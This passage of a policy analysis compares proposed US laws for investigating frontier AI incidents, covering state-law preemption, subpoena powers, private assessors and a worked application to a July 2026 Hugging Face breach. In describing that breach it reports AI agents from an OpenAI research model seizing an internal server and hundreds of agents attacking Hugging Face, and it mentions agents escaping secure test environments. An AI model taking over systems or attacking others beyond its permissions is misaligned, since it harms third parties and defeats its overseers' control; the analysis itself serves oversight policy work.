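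Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, has published a framework but no bill text. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), she proposes that NIST write binding safety standards, including standards for agents that escape from secure test environments, and that developers pass an independent audit before releasing a model. Developers would also have to give testers and auditors the access they need to investigate serious incidents, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. If Congress enacted this, auditors would have a right to examine what went wrong, but Congress would still have to decide who could compel testimony.

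### What would happen to state laws?

The June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but "net-negative as written" because it would displace so many state laws. Bullock, like Arnold and Llerena, writes for the Institute for Law & AI.

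The FRONTIER Act would override state law on fewer subjects, but the override has no end date. States could not impose new substantive obligations on developers about risk disclosures, outside audits or incident reports. California would probably lose the incident reports it gets under SB 53, and Illinois could lose its audits. In return, state attorneys general could sign up to receive the federal reports and could sue developers that broke the federal reporting rules.

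The bill leaves in place general laws that do not single out AI developers, so California's lawsuit against OpenAI could probably continue.

On November 19, Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum, so that federal law would override only state laws that protect the public less. Broadband Breakfast reported on November 26 that Trahan had not yet published new bill text. Representative Ted Lieu of California is drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure that would also set a minimum.

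Published accounts of the two investigating boards mention no limits on state law. Neither board could write rules for developers, so state laws would have little to conflict with.

### How the designs compare

The table grades four of the bills as if they were in force. The grades for the two boards are based on published summaries, and the full texts could change some of them.

| Requirement | Markey's board | ROOT CAUSE Act board | FRONTIER Act | Warner's July bill |
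|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction | Partly met: major cyber incidents and near misses, but not other AI incidents | Partly met: major cyber incidents | Met: covers catastrophic risk, including internal use | Partly met: only models on their way to release |
| Notice of incidents | Not met: near-miss reports are voluntary | Partly met: CISA will receive victims' reports once its rule takes effect | Met: 72 hours, even if nobody is hurt | Not met: reports are voluntary |
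| Preservation of evidence | Partly met: destroying records to obstruct an inquiry is already a crime | Partly met: for the same reason | Partly met: assessment material for five years, but not agents' logs | Not met: no duty to keep incident records |
| Compulsory process | Met: subpoenas | Not met: no reported subpoena power | Partly met: assessors can demand access, but officials cannot subpoena | Partly met: access to models only |
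| Expert access | Partly met: no reported right to run models | Not met: no reported right of access | Partly met: private assessors get access to systems and staff | Partly met: the NSA can run models awaiting release |
| Published findings | Met: public reports | Partly met: recommendations, but no reported duty to publish them | Partly met: redacted assessments and anonymized incident summaries | Partly met: an incident database, but no reports on causes |

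Markey's board could compel testimony and would have to publish its findings, while the FRONTIER Act would require developers to report incidents and give specialist assessors access to their systems. Congress could combine the two by sending the 72-hour incident reports to the board and giving its staff the same right of access as the assessors.

### Two designs applied to the Hugging Face breach

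If Markey's board had existed in July 2026, it would have learned of the breach on July 16, when Hugging Face disclosed it, or a little earlier if Hugging Face had contacted it. The board would then have had to decide whether an attack on a platform for sharing AI models was a major incident within its authority. Hugging Face is not a federal system, and whether it counts as critical infrastructure is debatable, but it would have been odd for the board to decline to investigate an unprecedented attack by hundreds of AI agents.

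Until July 20 neither the board nor OpenAI would have known whose agents were responsible. After that, the board could have subpoenaed internal messages about the decisions to continue the test on June 27 and to resume it on July 7. It could have questioned under oath the employees who made those decisions, and OpenAI could not have limited the inquiry to events after June 26. To rerun the research model, the board would have needed either OpenAI's agreement or the power to test systems, as the NTSB has, and the published summaries do not mention such a power. The board's final report would have been public, but it might have taken a year or more.

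Under the FRONTIER Act, the government might have learned of the problem before the attack. If the internal system takeover that OpenAI's staff discovered on July 5 counted as a "loss of control", OpenAI would have had to report it by July 8, three days before the agents began attacking Hugging Face. The under secretary could have asked why OpenAI had already restarted the tests.

OpenAI could plausibly have declined to report, arguing that its staff had not lost control of the model because they repaired the system and could still shut the agents down. On that reading, the deadline would have been July 23, 72 hours after the company discovered Hugging Face's credentials. OpenAI told the public on July 21 anyway, so reporting under the law would have gained very little time. The under secretary could reduce this problem by issuing guidance with examples of what counts.

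The government would also have struggled to stop the tests on July 5, because an emergency order requires a risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. Agents that seize one company's internal server do not obviously create such a risk.

Under the bill, the under secretary could have ordered an assessment after the breach. The assessors would have had a right to OpenAI's logs, systems and staff, a right METR and Redwood never had. But their task would have been to judge whether the company adequately controls catastrophic risks, and they could have done that without finding out why these agents attacked. The public might not have seen the result, because the bill's duty to publish refers to regular assessments and does not clearly cover those ordered after an incident.

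The assessor might also have had to judge its own earlier work. Under the bill, an assessor can lose its license if a model it verified turns out to be inadequately controlled, unless it had warned the developer and recommended a sufficient remedy. An assessor that had approved OpenAI's safeguards in the spring would have had a strong reason to find in August that they had been adequate. The under secretary could avoid this conflict by assigning a different licensed assessor, and Congress could require that.

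### Objections to a new investigator

Developers already face federal, state and congressional inquiries, and another investigator would ask many of the same people for many of the same records. This overlap is a good reason to coordinate the inquiries, but it does not show that a new one is unnecessary, because none of the existing inquiries is required to explain what caused the breach. A public technical account could also spare the others the expense of producing their own. Congress could also copy the rule that gives most NTSB investigations priority.

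The risk of leaks is more serious. Trade secrets could reach competitors, and anyone who stole a model's weights could run the model without its safeguards. This objection applies most strongly to Warner's July bill, which would send the weights of every new frontier model to the NSA. The NSA is among the government's best agencies at protecting secrets, yet in 2017 the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from it. Criminals and foreign governments soon used the tools to damage computers around the world.

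An investigator can usually examine a model on the developer's premises without needing its own copy of the weights. The FRONTIER Act lets developers set narrow security rules for their assessors and requires assessors to report any serious limit on their access. The objection is therefore persuasive against routinely collecting weights, but much less so against supervised tests on the developer's machines.

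Companies may report less if the government can use their reports against them. Aviation has dealt with this problem since 1976 through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system and removes names from the reports, and the FAA generally does not penalize pilots for unintentional violations they report promptly. Pilots, controllers and others have submitted more than two million reports.

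Markey's plan for anonymous near-miss reports follows the same idea, but anonymity would be harder to protect in AI than in aviation. Thousands of pilots might have filed any given aviation report, whereas so few companies train frontier models that anyone who followed the news could probably identify the developer from a description of the incident.

The FRONTIER Act is tougher and would fine developers that fail to report. This would work well for obvious incidents. But in doubtful cases the developer first decides whether it has lost control of a model, and its lawyers will know that the report may go to state attorneys general. The bill does not limit how those officials can use the report. CISA's cyber reporting law does, and Congress could add similar limits here while still letting investigators use evidence they obtain in other ways.

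Developers could also gain influence over an investigator by supplying its experts. Warner's July bill would put people from AI companies on its board. Members would have to disclose their financial interests and stay out of votes that would directly benefit them or their employers. That rule suits a board that writes testing methods, but it would work badly for an investigator because frontier developers compete so closely that a finding against OpenAI could help Google or Anthropic.

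Excluding everyone with industry ties would leave very few candidates. The Washington Times (2024) made a similar point about the Cyber Safety Review Board, since cybersecurity specialists often move between government and private companies. It would probably be better to let developers' engineers explain their systems, as manufacturers' engineers do in NTSB investigations, while independent staff choose the tests and write the conclusions.

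### Could private auditors replace an agency?

The White House Accord, the FRONTIER Act and Cantwell's framework all rely on private auditors or assessors. Unlike federal agencies, these auditors and assessors can pay market salaries and start work without waiting for Congress to fund a large new staff. By visiting a developer often, they would also learn how its systems normally behave, which an investigator arriving after an incident would have to learn from the beginning.

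The main worry about private auditors is that the developer hires them. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts while earning $52 million from the company in 2000, about half of it for non-audit work. After Enron collapsed, Congress limited the non-audit services that firms could sell to companies they audited and created a board to inspect audit firms.

The FRONTIER Act includes some of these protections. Assessors would have to get a license, show that they were independent of the AI industry, and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether there were enough assessors and whether they were independent. But the bill would also shield licensed assessors from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except when their willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. This immunity may persuade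 more firms to enter the market, but it removes one of the usual reasons for an auditor to be careful.

This market would also take time to build. The under secretary would have six months to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would not need an assessor until a year after the first suitable one received a license. So a law enacted in early 2027 might not produce regular assessments until the second half of 2028.

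On September 16, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Senate leaders for government safety standards and mandatory independent audits. In their letter, which ARI (2026) published, they argue that voluntary access reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". The groups are right that audits should be mandatory if Congress wants to rely on them. But even mandatory audits would not fully replace an investigator, because auditors cannot compel witnesses to testify under oath, and sometimes an auditor's own failure will need to be investigated.

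### What could Congress pass?

Sponsors have little time left in the current Congress. Lieu wants the House to pass his AI Kill Switch Act before January 3, but the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee in late November. The FRONTIER Act was before the Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and another House committee is also entitled to review parts of it. Government funding runs out on December 11, so leaders could attach a smaller AI measure to a spending bill. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that isn't enacted before the new Congress begins in January.

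The new Congress will be more receptive to proposals for an investigator of AI developers. Democrats will control both houses, and Lieu will hold the fourth-highest post in the House Democratic leadership. Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee from 2021 to 2025, is in line to replace Cruz as its chair. Senators have also discussed a committee devoted to AI, which the Senate could create by its own resolution. Such a committee could give AI bills more attention, but it would compete with Commerce and other committees that already claim jurisdiction over AI.

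Democrats will still need Republican votes, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump can veto any that pass. Thune, the Republican leader, has held talks on AI legislation with Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. MeriTalk reports that senators left for the pre-election recess without advancing a comprehensive package.

State laws are likely to be the hardest issue in these negotiations. Lieu has said he would reject federal standards that prevent states from going further, while many Republicans support federal rules mainly because they would replace differing state laws. Trahan's November proposal moves the Democratic side further from the bill she wrote with Obernolte, and it is unclear whether he will support the new proposal.

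A board that investigates without regulating could avoid much of this dispute. Members of both parties have sponsored one, and developers might prefer it to licensing or emergency shutdowns. The main disagreement would probably be about subpoenas. When senators considered giving the Cyber Safety Review Board subpoena power in 2024, an industry witness objected. Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a research organization, called the subpoena "a basic and useful mechanism" for cases in which companies have a financial reason to withhold information. The Hugging Face breach supports Herr's view, since nobody without a subpoena has been able to examine how OpenAI's staff handled the warnings.

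Trump has not endorsed any of these bills. If his Super Intelligence Force recommends an investigating board when it reports to him around February 1, Republican support would be much easier to find.
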